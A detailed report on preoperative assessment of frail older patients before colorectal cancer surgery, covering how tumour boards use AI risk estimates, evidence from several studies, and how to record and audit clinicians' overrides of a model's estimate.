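The anaesthetist finds an easy airway and a normal heart scan. The woman reports on the activity questionnaire that she can walk to the corner shop but has to stop halfway up the stairs. This is consistent with the loss of strength already included in the 8% estimate, so the anaesthetist does not change it.

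The geriatrician gives her a 5 on the Clinical Frailty Scale. She scores poorly on a memory test, and her daughter says she has been muddling her tablets since the summer. Her blood pressure drops sharply when she stands, which may explain the falls, and she takes two medicines to lower it. She also takes a sleeping tablet and a bladder medicine that can cause confusion. She has lost 5 kg and lives alone in a first-floor flat.

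None of this moves her 30-day risk of death very far, but the geriatrician is much more worried about her independence. If the first plan went ahead, the geriatrician would expect the following three months after surgery:

| Outcome | Out of 100 people like her |
|---|---|
| Living at home as before | 60 |
| At home but needing help every day | 18 |
| In a care home | 12 |
| Dead | 10 |

The specialist estimates a 30% chance that she will survive but lose her independence, more than seven times the model's estimate of her risk of death. These figures are one person's judgement, so the hospital should record them and check them against what happens, as it would with a model's estimates.

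The geriatrician also puts her risk of delirium at 40%. The pooled trials suggest how much a geriatric assessment and the care that follows might lower it:

odds before: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

odds after: 0.67 × 0.63 = 0.42

risk after: 0.42 / 1.42 = 30%

The interval around the trial result gives a range of 24% to 36%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many trial patients had broken hips. The geriatrician leaves the estimated chance of losing independence at 30% because the trials don't support lowering it.

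The team then changes the plan:

| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | In two weeks | In four weeks, or sooner if the bowel starts to block |
| Medicines | No change | Stop the bladder medicine and one blood pressure tablet, and taper the sleeping tablet |
| Preparation | Information leaflet | Food supplements, and strength exercises with her daughter's help |
| Operation | Surgeon decides about a stoma in theatre | Surgeon discusses a stoma with her beforehand |
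| After surgery | Ordinary ward | Critical care for the first night, then daily visits from the geriatric team |
| Discharge | Home after about five days | Rehabilitation place reserved, with home care ready to start |

A stoma is an opening that lets the bowel empty into a bag on the abdomen. It can avoid the risk of a leak where the bowel is rejoined, but a patient who can't change the bag without help might no longer be able to live alone. A model that predicts death would not capture that trade-off.

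The extra two weeks need a good reason because the tumour may grow or block the bowel. Exercise alone would not justify them, given the results of the home prehabilitation trial. Tapering the sleeping tablet safely and improving her nutrition are better reasons to wait. The surgeon has to agree that waiting is safe.

The geriatrician explains the figures to her and asks what she would accept. She says she could live with carers coming every day, but she would rather die than move into a nursing home. The 12% chance of that move worries her, and so does leaving the tumour alone. After hearing about a stent, she chooses the operation, and asks the team not to keep her on a breathing machine for weeks if things go badly. The geriatrician records this where the critical care team will see it. Another patient with the same figures might reasonably have chosen the stent.

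### When to refer

The anaesthetist should not need a high model estimate to involve a geriatrician. In England and Wales, the standard for emergency bowel surgery is that patients aged 80 or over, and frail patients aged 65 or over, should have a review by a geriatrician's team. For planned surgery, a hospital could ask anaesthetists to refer an older patient if any of these apply:

- a Clinical Frailty Scale score of 5 or more, or a Risk Analysis Index score of 37 or more
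- a poor result on a memory test, or earlier delirium
- a fall or a clear loss of function in the past six months
- medicines that could cause confusion or falls and that the anaesthetist can't safely change alone
- a serious chance that she will not return to her present home
- an independent estimate at least double the model's, with frailty as the main reason

Some patients need only part of the assessment. For example, a patient whose only problem is weight loss may just need a dietitian. *Implementation of a Risk Analysis Index-Based Preoperative Frailty Screening and Management Program* (Khalighi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a veterans' hospital where orthopaedic staff used the frailty score to refer patients to rehabilitation, nutrition or geriatric services.

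A joint meeting takes up several specialists' time, so it should be for decisions that one of them can't make alone. The anaesthetist or geriatrician should call one if:

- either of them doubts that the operation is worthwhile
- they recommend different plans
- the patient says she would refuse an outcome that one of them thinks is likely
- a safer plan would mean a different operation or a long delay
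- she may not be able to make the decision herself

The surgeon has to attend the review, because changing or cancelling the operation affects how the disease progresses. The chair doesn't have to be a doctor. *Nurse practitioner–led initiative improves care in frail patients* (2025) describes a high-risk surgery board at a veterans' hospital that grew out of a project led by a nurse practitioner.

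The hospital should estimate the workload before it fixes the criteria. In the Pittsburgh data, 4.8% of patients scored 42 or above on the Risk Analysis Index. With a cut-off of 42, a hospital with 5,000 similar operations a year would refer about 240 people, or five a week, and a cut-off of 37 would add more. If the geriatricians can see only five a week, starting with the higher cut-off is better than letting frail patients with cancer wait for an appointment. In an emergency, the operation may have to come first, and the geriatrician can see the patient on the ward in the following days.

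## Review by multidisciplinary teams and tumour boards

A cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT), or tumour board, recommends a treatment for each patient on its list. An AI risk estimate is useful to the team if it could change the recommendation or the way the hospital prepares the patient. Most research on AI in these meetings has instead tested whether a language model recommends the same treatment as the team. The main exception is AID-SIM-2, a simulation with real tumour boards in Denmark and Norway, which Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) describe in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*. None of this research compared showing teams the estimate before they formed their own view with showing it afterwards, so the procedure below relies partly on judgement.

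### Running the meeting

Tumour boards have little time to review AI risk estimates. The University of Oxford, which is piloting an AI assistant for these meetings, cites a Cancer Research UK review that found teams often have less than two minutes to discuss a case. At two minutes each, 30 patients take an hour. If four of them need six minutes each because surgery is in doubt or the clinicians disagree with the model, the meeting runs 16 minutes longer, which a hospital could accommodate, but it could not give all 30 patients that much time.

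Most of the work therefore has to be done before the meeting. Bräuner, Mashkoor and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Conducting a Multidisciplinary Team Conference and Short- and Long-Term Outcomes*, note that in some Danish centres patients first meet the surgeon after the meeting. The team works from the referral, scans and pathology results, and rarely knows what the patient wants. The paper suggests that a nurse could see the patient first to assess how well the patient functions and review their medicines. The nurse could also check the facts used in the risk estimate and ask which outcomes the patient would accept.

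If the team discussed the 78-year-old woman with the bowel tumour before that visit, nobody would know about her falls, her mix-ups with her tablets or her dread of a nursing home. The team could still agree on the stage of the tumour and list the possible treatments, but it should leave the decision about surgery until the anaesthetist and geriatrician have seen her.

The person who checked the estimate, usually the anaesthetist or a preoperative nurse, should present it. They should state the outcome and time span it covers, and mention any important fact the model lacks. "High risk" alone is too vague, because one member may take it to mean death within 30 days and another a slow recovery.

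Members who can judge the patient's fitness should write down their own risk estimates before the meeting. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and a geriatrician can do this, but a pathologist who has seen only the tumour has no basis for a figure. An anaesthetist who has already seen the model's output should bring the estimate she recorded before seeing it. The chair then shows all the clinicians' figures at once, so that junior members can't adjust theirs to match the senior surgeon's.

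The team could see the model's estimate at the start, after members have given their own figures, or after choosing a treatment. In half of the AID-SIM-2 meetings, the case material included the model's risk group. A head and neck cancer board in Mainz saw AI output only after reaching its decision (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*). Waiting until the end protects the team's independence best, but a busy team may be reluctant to reopen a decision it has just made. For a risk estimate, it seems best to show the model's figure after members have given their own, because their figures are already on record and the treatment is still open.

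For the 78-year-old, the meeting might go like this:

| Step | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and options | Surgeon and radiologist | The surgeon could remove the tumour, and a stent is possible |
| Clinicians' estimates | Chair | Surgeon 5%, anaesthetist 8%, geriatrician 8% risk of death within 30 days |
| Model's estimate | Anaesthetist | 4%, without any information about her falls |
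| Her wishes | Geriatrician | She would accept daily carers but not a nursing home |
| Recommendation | Chair | Surgery in four weeks with a critical care bed, and a stent as the alternative |
| Record | Meeting co-ordinator | The team's 8%, the model's 4%, the reason for the gap and any dissent |

Whoever speaks for the patient's wishes should have asked the patient about them. Some AID-SIM-2 participants wanted less emotion in meetings. One called it "just noise", and two complained about colleagues who argue from sympathy, for example because a patient has a holiday home in Provence. Sympathy is a poor reason to lower a risk estimate, but if the patient's main goal is to spend one more summer in that house, the team needs to know because it could affect which treatment suits them.

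The patient and the treating surgeon make the final decision. If the patient chooses something else, or the surgeon learns something in clinic that changes the plan, the surgeon should tell the team.

### What happened in AID-SIM-2

Four colorectal cancer centres each held four simulated meetings in their usual rooms. The 28 clinicians included 19 colorectal surgeons, three oncologists, three radiologists and two pathologists. In five of the 16 meetings, a researcher stood in for an absent specialist.

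The cases were 24 real patients who had undergone surgery at another centre at least a year earlier. Each centre discussed all 24, six per meeting, for a total of 96 decisions across the centres. The model, AID-SURG, predicts the risk of death within a year of planned colorectal cancer surgery and assigns patients to group A (under 1%), B (1–5%), C (5–15%) or D (over 15%). For each patient, the team recommended a treatment and chose one of the same four groups. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so 16 of the 24 patients were in group C or D.

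The meetings differed in what the team could see. MDT+ is a web application that always shows the same clinical facts in the same place. The counts below come from the paper's case-by-case results.

| What the team saw | Decisions | Team chose a different group from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary referral notes | 24 | 3 |
| Notes and the model's group | 24 | 8 |
| MDT+ | 24 | 4 |
| MDT+ and the model's group | 24 | 4 |

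Teams chose a different risk group from the model's in 12 of 48 decisions (25%) when they could see the model's choice, and in 7 of 48 (15%) when they could not. They never differed from the model by more than one group. It is surprising that teams disagreed more often when they could see the model's choice, because people usually move towards a number they have seen.

The gap is too small to mean much, though. If seeing the model's group had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about three times in ten. That calculation treats the 96 decisions as independent, but four teams discussed the same 24 patients. One meeting at one centre accounted for four of the 12 differences. The centres also seem to have gone through the four set-ups in the same order, so practice may have affected the later meetings. Bräuner and colleagues conclude that the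 type of decision support affected clinicians' risk predictions, but these counts can't establish that. Their summary percentages also don't quite match the case-by-case results. For example, they report that clinicians put patients in group B 17% of the time, but the figure from the individual decisions is 14%.

The study also can't show whether the teams or the model estimated risk more accurately. At least a year had passed since each operation, so the researchers could have compared both sets of risk groups with actual deaths. The paper doesn't include this comparison, which would have been weak with only 24 patients.

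When teams disagreed with the model, they more often chose a lower group (12 decisions) than a higher one (7). Nine of the 12 involved group D patients, who could only be moved to a lower group.

The four teams also disagreed on the risk group for half of the patients. For two patients, the same two centres recommended removing the right side of the colon, while the other two recommended immunotherapy. The centres had different displays for the two patients, so local practice is a more likely explanation for this split than the displays.

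Of the 24 clinicians who answered the questionnaire, 67% preferred MDT+ with the model. All 12 clinicians interviewed agreed that the main benefit would be more consistent care, especially in prehabilitation, which now depends heavily on which surgeon a patient sees. Several surgeons thought that they already agreed with the model but that their colleagues did not.

They also had worries. One expected to question the model less after using it every day. Another wanted to see what was raising each patient's risk, because a team can treat anaemia or low weight but not old age. Many insisted on being free to disagree with the model.

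These opinions come from a favourable setting. The research team had developed both tools, and the first author ran the training, the simulations and the interviews. Clinicians interested in the tools were also more likely to give feedback, so a sceptical team might react differently.

### The patient who was bleeding

One AID-SIM-2 case shows how a team can misuse a risk group that may well be correct. The patient had a continuously bleeding tumour in the caecum, the first part of the large bowel. She needed repeated transfusions, and even after one her haemoglobin was dangerously low at 4.3 mmol/L (about 69 g/L). She also had several other illnesses and could do little physically. All this put her in group D, and many of the team began to doubt whether she should have surgery.

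Then one surgeon said loudly, "But she is bleeding!" and most of the team changed their minds. Removing the tumour would stop the bleeding, which could make her feel better and improve her chance of survival. In the interview afterwards, a colleague asked what the team would be waiting for if it postponed the operation.

The surgeon's point holds even if the patient's risk of dying within a year of surgery was above 15%. The model did not estimate her risk without surgery, which for someone who keeps bleeding may be higher than her risk with it. The model also counted her anaemia as raising the risk of the operation, although the operation was the best treatment for the anaemia.

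Bräuner and colleagues use the case to explain why clinicians worry that a model could lead to too little surgery. The case is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the colleague remembered the exchange as happening in the first simulation, when the study gave teams only ordinary referral notes. If the colleague was right, the team may have become too cautious without seeing the model's output.

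Either way, the outcome depended on one person speaking up. Whenever a high risk estimate makes the team hesitate, a chair can reduce this dependence by asking what is likely to happen to the patient without the operation and whether the operation would correct any of the problems that raise the risk.

### Language models in live tumour boards

Researchers have also tried language models in real meetings. These models recommended treatments rather than estimating surgical risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about risk estimates. The results do show how often a team changes its mind after seeing AI output.

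*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) summarises a prospective study by Perez and colleagues in which teams used a language model during their discussions of several types of cancer. The model's input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%, but these percentages don't show whether the new recommendations were better than the old ones.

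The Mainz study was much smaller, with 17 patients. Buhr and colleagues gave each patient's registration details to two language models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so the data never left the hospital. Board members did not know in advance which patients had AI recommendations. They discussed each case as usual, reached a decision and only then saw the models' recommendations.

The board changed one of its 17 recommendations, adding a follow-up examination after one of the models, gemma-3-12b, flagged an unexpected finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. That is 6% of patients, but with so few in the study the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. The ethics committee also kept the number down by allowing a change only if the AI output identified something the board had overlooked or misjudged, so members could not switch to an equally reasonable treatment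 they preferred.

Board members also reported potentially hazardous information in 25 of 93 ratings for gemma-3-12b, the model that found the overlooked scan result, and in 14 of 83 for gpt-oss-20b. Some outputs ignored earlier radiotherapy that was in the notes, and one mistook a diagnostic tonsillectomy for an attempt to cure the cancer. Both models are far weaker than the best ones available now, so the error rates are probably out of date. The scan result that the model found is more useful as a finding, because a team can verify an overlooked fact in seconds.

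Teams may change their recommendations more often when someone returns disputed cases to them. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes a study of stage II colon cancer in which ChatGPT and the team disagreed about treatment after surgery in about 30% of cases. When the team saw those cases again with the AI output, it changed its recommendation in roughly half of them. These changes don't prove that the AI's advice was persuasive, because a team that gets back only its disputed cases may suspect that it made a mistake, and it might have changed some of those decisions on a second look without any AI.

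A larger study from Ukraine reports better results, but its design makes them hard to interpret. In Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, a board that disagreed with the AI had to discuss the patient again. Doctors changed the treatment plan within six months for 15.5% of patients whose plan came from the board and the AI together, compared with 25.1% of those whose plan came from the board alone. The paper doesn't explain how patients came to be in each group. The study also excluded patients who were over 60 or had a moderate or severe second illness, which rules out most of the patients whose surgical risk is hard to judge.

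Some of the study's figures also contradict each other. For a combined measure of changes in diagnosis and treatment plan, it reports 28.1% with the board alone and 14.7% with the board and AI. If the measure counts patients with either change, 14.7% is too low, because 15.5% of the board-and-AI group had a new treatment plan. If it counts only patients with both, 28.1% is too high, because 25.1% of the board-only group had a new plan.

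### Agreement with the team is a poor measure of correctness

Most studies of language models in cancer care score a model by how often it agrees with the tumour board, which treats the board's decisions as always correct. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, 29 of which compared the model's output with the board's actual decisions.

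Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*. They took 30 patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer, and compared both ChatGPT's advice and the board's advice with the German guidelines. ChatGPT had access to the guidelines, and the researchers used the majority answer from three runs. ChatGPT fully matched the guideline in 21 of the 30 cases, and so did the board, but they were not the same 21:

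| | Board matched the guideline | Board did not |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT matched the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| ChatGPT did not | 4 | 5 |

A study that used the board's decisions as its standard would count ChatGPT as wrong in the four cases where only ChatGPT followed the guideline (top right). Both ChatGPT and the board departed from the guideline in five other cases (bottom right), and the study would count ChatGPT as correct in any of these where they departed in the same way.

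A guideline isn't a perfect standard either. A board may have good reason to depart from it, for example when a patient is too frail for chemotherapy. In colorectal cancer, where ChatGPT matched the guideline in only five of ten cases, the guideline sometimes allows more than one treatment. A single surgical oncologist wrote all the reference recommendations, so another specialist might have scored some cases differently.

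In colorectal cancer, reported agreement between AI and multidisciplinary teams varies widely. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study of 1,423 cases in which three language models agreed with the team 62.5–65.4% of the time. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* reports that a Gemini model with access to guidelines reached 85.0% exact agreement in a study of 300 patients. The higher figure doesn't show that Gemini gave better advice, because the studies used different patients, models and definitions of agreement, and the larger one excluded cases in which a model's answers varied between runs.

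A study of 100 patients is more informative because it checked disagreements against the German guideline, whereas an overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish mistakes from acceptable alternatives. ChatGPT-4's recommendations fully matched the multidisciplinary team's in 72.5% of discussions before treatment. When they differed substantially, the team's recommendation followed the guideline 94.1% of the time, so most of those disagreements were probably ChatGPT's mistakes. When they differed only partly, both recommendations followed the guideline in 70% of cases.

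Researchers can also raise agreement by telling the model what the team has already worked out. In 30 patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver, agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% when the prompt stated whether surgeons could remove the liver tumours. Judging whether the tumours can be removed is one of the hardest parts of the team's job, so the higher figure reflects the model's ability to choose a suitable treatment after somebody else has made that judgement.

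A model's rate of agreement with a board also needs to be compared with a human specialist's. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, ChatGPT-4 agreed with a board about radiotherapy for brain tumours in 76% of cases, while an independent specialist agreed with the board in about 90%. Boards can differ from each other much more than this specialist differed from the board. *The imitation game* compared language models with 21 sarcoma centres that had all advised on the same five difficult cases. The centres' recommendations varied widely, so a model that agreed with one centre would have disagreed with others.

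A high rate of agreement between a model and a multidisciplinary team can hide dangerous recommendations for frail patients. A model that agreed with the team about nine fit patients but recommended a dangerous operation for a tenth, frail patient would still score 90%. Konzmann and colleagues describe a study in which models and boards often differed because the prompt left out frailty or the limits of local services. Another systematic review, *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, lists overtreatment of frail patients among the models' weaknesses.

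A trial called BEACON should provide a better test. According to TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, it gives 100 invented cases to five leading language models and to two independent boards for each type of cancer. The researchers can then see whether a model differs from a board more than the two boards differ from each other. The trial is due to finish in March 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Benchmarking AI for Clinical Oncology decisioNmaking (BEACON)*.

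Treatment advice is harder to check than a risk estimate because a patient receives only one treatment, so nobody learns what the alternative would have done. A hospital can compare risk estimates with actual deaths, and it should do so even if the team and the model usually agree, because both may overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### Whether MDT discussion itself improves outcomes

In colorectal cancer, the evidence that multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings improve patients' outcomes is mixed. This makes the meetings less reassuring as a safeguard against bad AI output, which is how hospitals often present them.

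*Improved Overall Survival of Colorectal Cancer under Multidisciplinary Team* (Peng, Cheng and Cheng, 2021) pooled 11 studies with 30,814 patients and reported the most favourable result. Patients in the multidisciplinary team groups had a 19% lower death rate over time (hazard ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.69–0.94). The groups did not clearly differ in deaths soon after surgery (odds ratio 0.84, 0.44–1.61), the outcome that most surgical risk models predict.

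The groups in such comparisons may differ for reasons unrelated to the meeting. Munro, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Do Multidisciplinary Team (MDT) processes influence survival in patients with colorectal cancer?*, followed 586 patients in the Tayside region of Scotland. Five years after diagnosis, 63.1% of patients whose doctors had carried out the MDT's recommendation had not died of their cancer, compared with 48.2% of the other patients. The second group included both patients the team had never discussed and patients whose doctors had not carried out its recommendation. A patient who became too ill for the recommended treatment, or died before it could start, would be in that group. Part of the 15-point difference may therefore reflect how ill those patients were.

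In a study of Danish national registers, Bräuner and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by matching 3,143 patients whom an MDT had discussed before planned colorectal cancer surgery with 3,143 similar patients whom no MDT had discussed.

| Outcome | MDT compared with no MDT (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Major complications within 30 days | odds ratio 0.98 (0.68–1.43) |
| Death within 1 year | hazard ratio 0.95 (0.81–1.12) |
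| Death within 5 years | hazard ratio 0.95 (0.87–1.04) |
| Recurrence, new tumour or death within 5 years | hazard ratio 0.95 (0.85–1.06) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The intervals still allow a modest benefit, such as a 10% lower death rate over five years, but a reduction as large as Peng and colleagues' 19% looks unlikely in these patients.

In a separate analysis of patients with more advanced disease, matching removed most of the apparent benefit of the MDT meeting. Before matching, 79.3% of the MDT group went on to further cancer treatment after surgery, compared with 71.9% of the others. After matching, the figures were 74.2% and 72.4%.

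One explanation is that Danish surgeons follow national guidelines with or without a meeting, so most patients get the same treatment either way. If so, MDTs might help more where practice varies more, or for patients whom the guidelines don't cover well. Matching can also miss differences that the records don't contain, and the researchers excluded the 30% of patients whose records didn't show whether an MDT had discussed them.

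Another limitation that matters for risk estimates is that the study included only patients who had surgery. If a meeting helps mainly by steering some frail patients towards a stent or no procedure, a comparison of surgical patients can't detect that benefit. AID-SIM-2 has a similar limitation, because all 24 of its patients had had an operation.

*The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice*, a systematic review, found that team meetings changed between 6% and 29% of treatment plans for colorectal cancer, with a weighted average of 16.2%. It also found that patients waited longer for treatment when a team discussed them. For a patient whose tumour could soon block her bowel, waiting a week for the next meeting may do more harm than the discussion does good. Her surgeon should be able to consult the anaesthetist and geriatrician by phone, go ahead, and report to the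 full team afterwards.

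## Recording an override and auditing overrides later

A hospital can find out whether its clinicians were right to overrule an AI risk estimate only if they recorded that estimate, their own estimate and their reasons at the time. A few months later, the supplier may have updated the model, newer blood results will have replaced the old ones, and the anaesthetist will probably know whether the patient lived, which affects her memory of what she thought before the operation. Software can fill in most of the record, leaving the clinician to add her own estimate, the reason and the action.

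### What the record should hold

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording each run of a model. Its nine fields hold the time and identifiers, the model's version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The software opens the record when the model starts and adds the outcome when it is known, which suits surgery because the outcome comes at least 30 days later. MedLog has no separate fields for an independent estimate, a final risk or dissent, so a surgical record needs to add them.

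The record should give the date and time of each input as well as its value. In a trial of MedLog at an intensive care unit in Bern, a model predicted circulatory failure partly from lactate, a blood test. As the latest lactate result aged from under two hours to over 22, the model's average predicted risk fell from 18% to 1%, even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The model had apparently learned that doctors repeat the test when they are worried, so an old result lowered its predicted risk. Earlier testing had missed most of this effect because it left out the times when results were missing. This evidence is indirect, but a surgical model that uses blood tests could have the same fault.

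For a language model, the inputs include the full prompt, and the record should keep the answer from every run because answers can vary between runs. At a hospital in San Diego, a language model processed patients' notes to help report on sepsis care. When the software repeatedly queried the model about whether a note showed that the patient had already gone home, the answers conflicted at least once for 36.6% of patients.

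The following entry is for the 78-year-old woman with the bowel tumour. The model is the invented one from the worked example on blood results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | Planned removal of a bowel tumour |
| Model and time | Version 2.1, run on 3 November 2026 at 10:14 |
| Outcome predicted | Death within 30 days of surgery |
| Inputs | Age 78; haemoglobin 118 g/L and creatinine 98 µmol/L, both from 27 October; none missing |
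| Corrections | The 10:09 run used an old haemoglobin of 86 and gave 7.3% |
| Model's estimate | 4.0% |
| Independent estimate | 8%, locked at 10:02 |
| Final risk | 8% |
| Reason | R1: two falls since the spring and marked loss of strength, which the model does not use |
| Action | Critical care bed for the first night; surgery in four weeks; stent offered |
| Reviewer | Consultant anaesthetist (name and staff number); MDT agreed on 10 November |
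| Dissent | Surgeon estimates 5% and thinks blood pressure tablets caused the falls, but accepts the bed |
| Patient's decision | Surgery, after hearing both figures |
| Outcome | To complete 30 days after surgery: whether she had the operation, what care she received, whether she is alive |

The recorded times show that the anaesthetist gave her estimate of 8% before either run of the model. The record should also include the surgeon's dissent, even though he accepted the plan, so that auditors can test his estimate of 5% as well.

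MedLog keeps its log separate from the legal medical record and can store links to clinical data instead of copies, which reduces the harm if the log leaks. The anaesthetist's reasoning should also go in the health record, where ward staff will see it and lawyers would look for it after a claim.

### Reason codes

A clinician can disagree with the estimated risk, or accept the estimate but depart from the usual action. An audit needs to separate these two kinds of override because only the first is evidence about the model's accuracy. If an anaesthetist accepts a 4% estimate but books a critical care bed because the patient has severe sleep apnoea, the patient's survival doesn't show whether the estimate was right.

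Eight codes are probably enough. Those starting with R change the risk, and those starting with A change only the action.

| Code | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model lacks an important fact | Two recent falls |
| R2 | The model has the fact but seems to give it the wrong weight | Severe anaemia barely changes the estimate |
| R3 | The model is known to be badly calibrated for this group | Estimates for patients over 85 have been too low |
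| R4 | Staff can't correct a wrong or missing input in time | No kidney test before an urgent operation |
| A1 | The patient wants a different plan | She declines critical care |
| A2 | Another problem calls for different care | Severe sleep apnoea |
| A3 | The usual action would not help this patient | A delay for exercise when the bowel may soon block |
| A4 | The hospital can't provide the usual action | No critical care bed |

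The clinician should choose one main code and add a sentence in her own words. If she changes both the risk and the usual action for that risk, she should choose one code from each group. The software should count corrected inputs and out-of-scope estimates separately, because neither is an override.

Postponing a decision shouldn't count as an override either, because counting it can badly distort the override rate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, primary care clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. But for 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those clinicians may have agreed with the alert and acted on it later. The list of reasons had no option for clinicians who thought the recommendation was wrong,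 so that disagreement appeared only in typed comments. In other comments, clinicians left the decision to another doctor or said the patient could not tolerate the drug.

### The rule in the AIDPRO-CRC trial

AIDPRO-CRC, a Danish randomised trial of AI-supported risk assessment before colorectal cancer surgery, has one of the few published rules for recording overrides of a surgical risk model. The model estimates the risk of death within a year and suggests one of four groups, from A (under 1%) to D (over 15%), with the same boundaries as in AID-SIM-2. According to MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, which reproduces an early version of the trial's registry entry, a surgeon who disagrees may always "overrule" the suggestion and put the patient in a different group, but must record this in the trial's software, the patient's health record and the trial's electronic data collection form.

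The application already holds the facts the surgeon entered, colleagues who will care for the patient can see the override in the health record, and researchers can count overrides from the trial form. Entering an override in all three by hand can cause mismatches, so a hospital adopting the rule should have the application send the entry to the health record and the trial form.

An audit would need the reason for each override, but the rule doesn't mention recording one. The registry entry also doesn't describe a step in which surgeons in the AI group choose a risk group before seeing the model's. Without that step, nobody can tell whether a surgeon who accepts group C would have chosen it anyway.

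The researchers may learn more from the control group about whether surgeons or the model estimate risk better. Surgeons there choose a risk group without seeing the model's choice, and the application records who chose it. Surgeons enter the model's inputs for every patient before the software assigns the patient to a trial group, so the researchers could later run the model on the control patients and compare its results with judgements it had not influenced.

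ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* reproduces a later version of the entry, which omits the sentence about overruling. The researchers rewrote much of the entry, so the omission doesn't show that they dropped the rule. The later version warns that estimates could be misleading if clinicians enter wrong or outdated data, which is another reason to store the inputs with the override. The first patient joined in October 2025, and the researchers expect to finish collecting data for the main outcomes in February 2027, according to the registry details on Syfrah.

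### How often clinicians override

Published override rates for AI surgical risk estimates are scarce. The closest figure comes from the AID-SIM-2 simulation, in which tumour boards that could see the model's risk group chose a different one in 12 of 48 decisions. Most other figures come from drug alerts, which are indirect evidence because clinicians usually accept or reject an alert but can adjust a risk estimate by a little or a lot.

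*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024. The alerts warned about prescribing certain painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. The study included surgical departments.

| Department | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
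| General surgery | 35 | 17% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 31% |
| Inpatient care | 462 | 14% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 57% |
| All departments, including others | 2,361 | 37% |

The general surgery figure represents only six overrides, so it could easily have been 10% or 30%.

Whether the patient had taken such a painkiller before mattered more than the department. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had, but only about 4% for those who had not. They presumably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again, though that may be wrong if the patient now needs a higher dose or a longer course. An auditor who saw only the overall override rate of 37% would not know that clinicians were relying on this history.

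Clinicians override some drug alerts more than 90% of the time, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. At that rate, overriding can become a habit, and clinicians may dismiss a correct warning along with the false ones.

A hospital shouldn't set a target override rate. A 2% rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking its estimates, and a 40% rate could mean that the model is poor or that the geriatricians know a lot that it doesn't take into account. The rate is useful mainly for noticing changes and comparing similar clinics. Reviewers need outcome data to judge whether the overrides were right.

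### Comparing the model with the reviewer

The fairest simple test is to compare the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) of the model's estimates with that of the reviewers' final estimates for the same overridden patients. The audit should include every override coded R in a fixed period, and the hospital should choose the period and the outcome before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, the cases people remember, usually deaths, will dominate the audit.

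The audit should review upward and downward overrides separately because mistakes in each direction harm patients differently. Wrongly raising a risk estimate can waste a critical care bed, delay an operation or discourage a patient from having surgery that would have helped her. If the estimate is wrongly lowered, she may be left on an ordinary ward when she needs closer monitoring.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 estimates for patients who went on to have surgery, and 50 of the patients died within 30 days, a rate of 5%. Reviewers overrode the risk for 80 of them, and four of the 80 died. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every upward override raised 4% to 8% and every downward override lowered 10% to 5%. For the upward overrides, the scores are:

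model: (3 × 0.96² + 57 × 0.04²) / 60 = 0.0476

reviewers: (3 × 0.92² + 57 × 0.08²) / 60 = 0.0484

| Overrides | Patients | Deaths | Model's Brier score | Reviewers' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised from 4% to 8% | 60 | 3 | 0.0476 | 0.0484 |
| Lowered from 10% to 5% | 20 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0475 |
| All | 80 | 4 | 0.0482 | 0.0482 |

Lower values are better, so the model did slightly better on patients whose risk the reviewers raised, and the reviewers did slightly better on those whose risk they lowered. Across all overrides, the model and the reviewers tied. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row might conclude that overriding makes no difference, while one that split the overrides by direction might tell its reviewers to stop raising risks.

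Neither conclusion would be reliable, because one more death in each group would reverse both results. With four deaths among the 60 patients, the reviewers would have a better Brier score than the model (0.0624 against 0.0629, where lower is better). With two deaths among the 20, the model would have the better score (0.0900 against 0.0925). When every patient in a group has the same pair of estimates, the estimate closer to the observed death rate gets the better score. For the upward overrides, the midpoint between the two estimates is 6%, or 3.6 deaths in 60 patients, so the result depends on whether three or four patients die.

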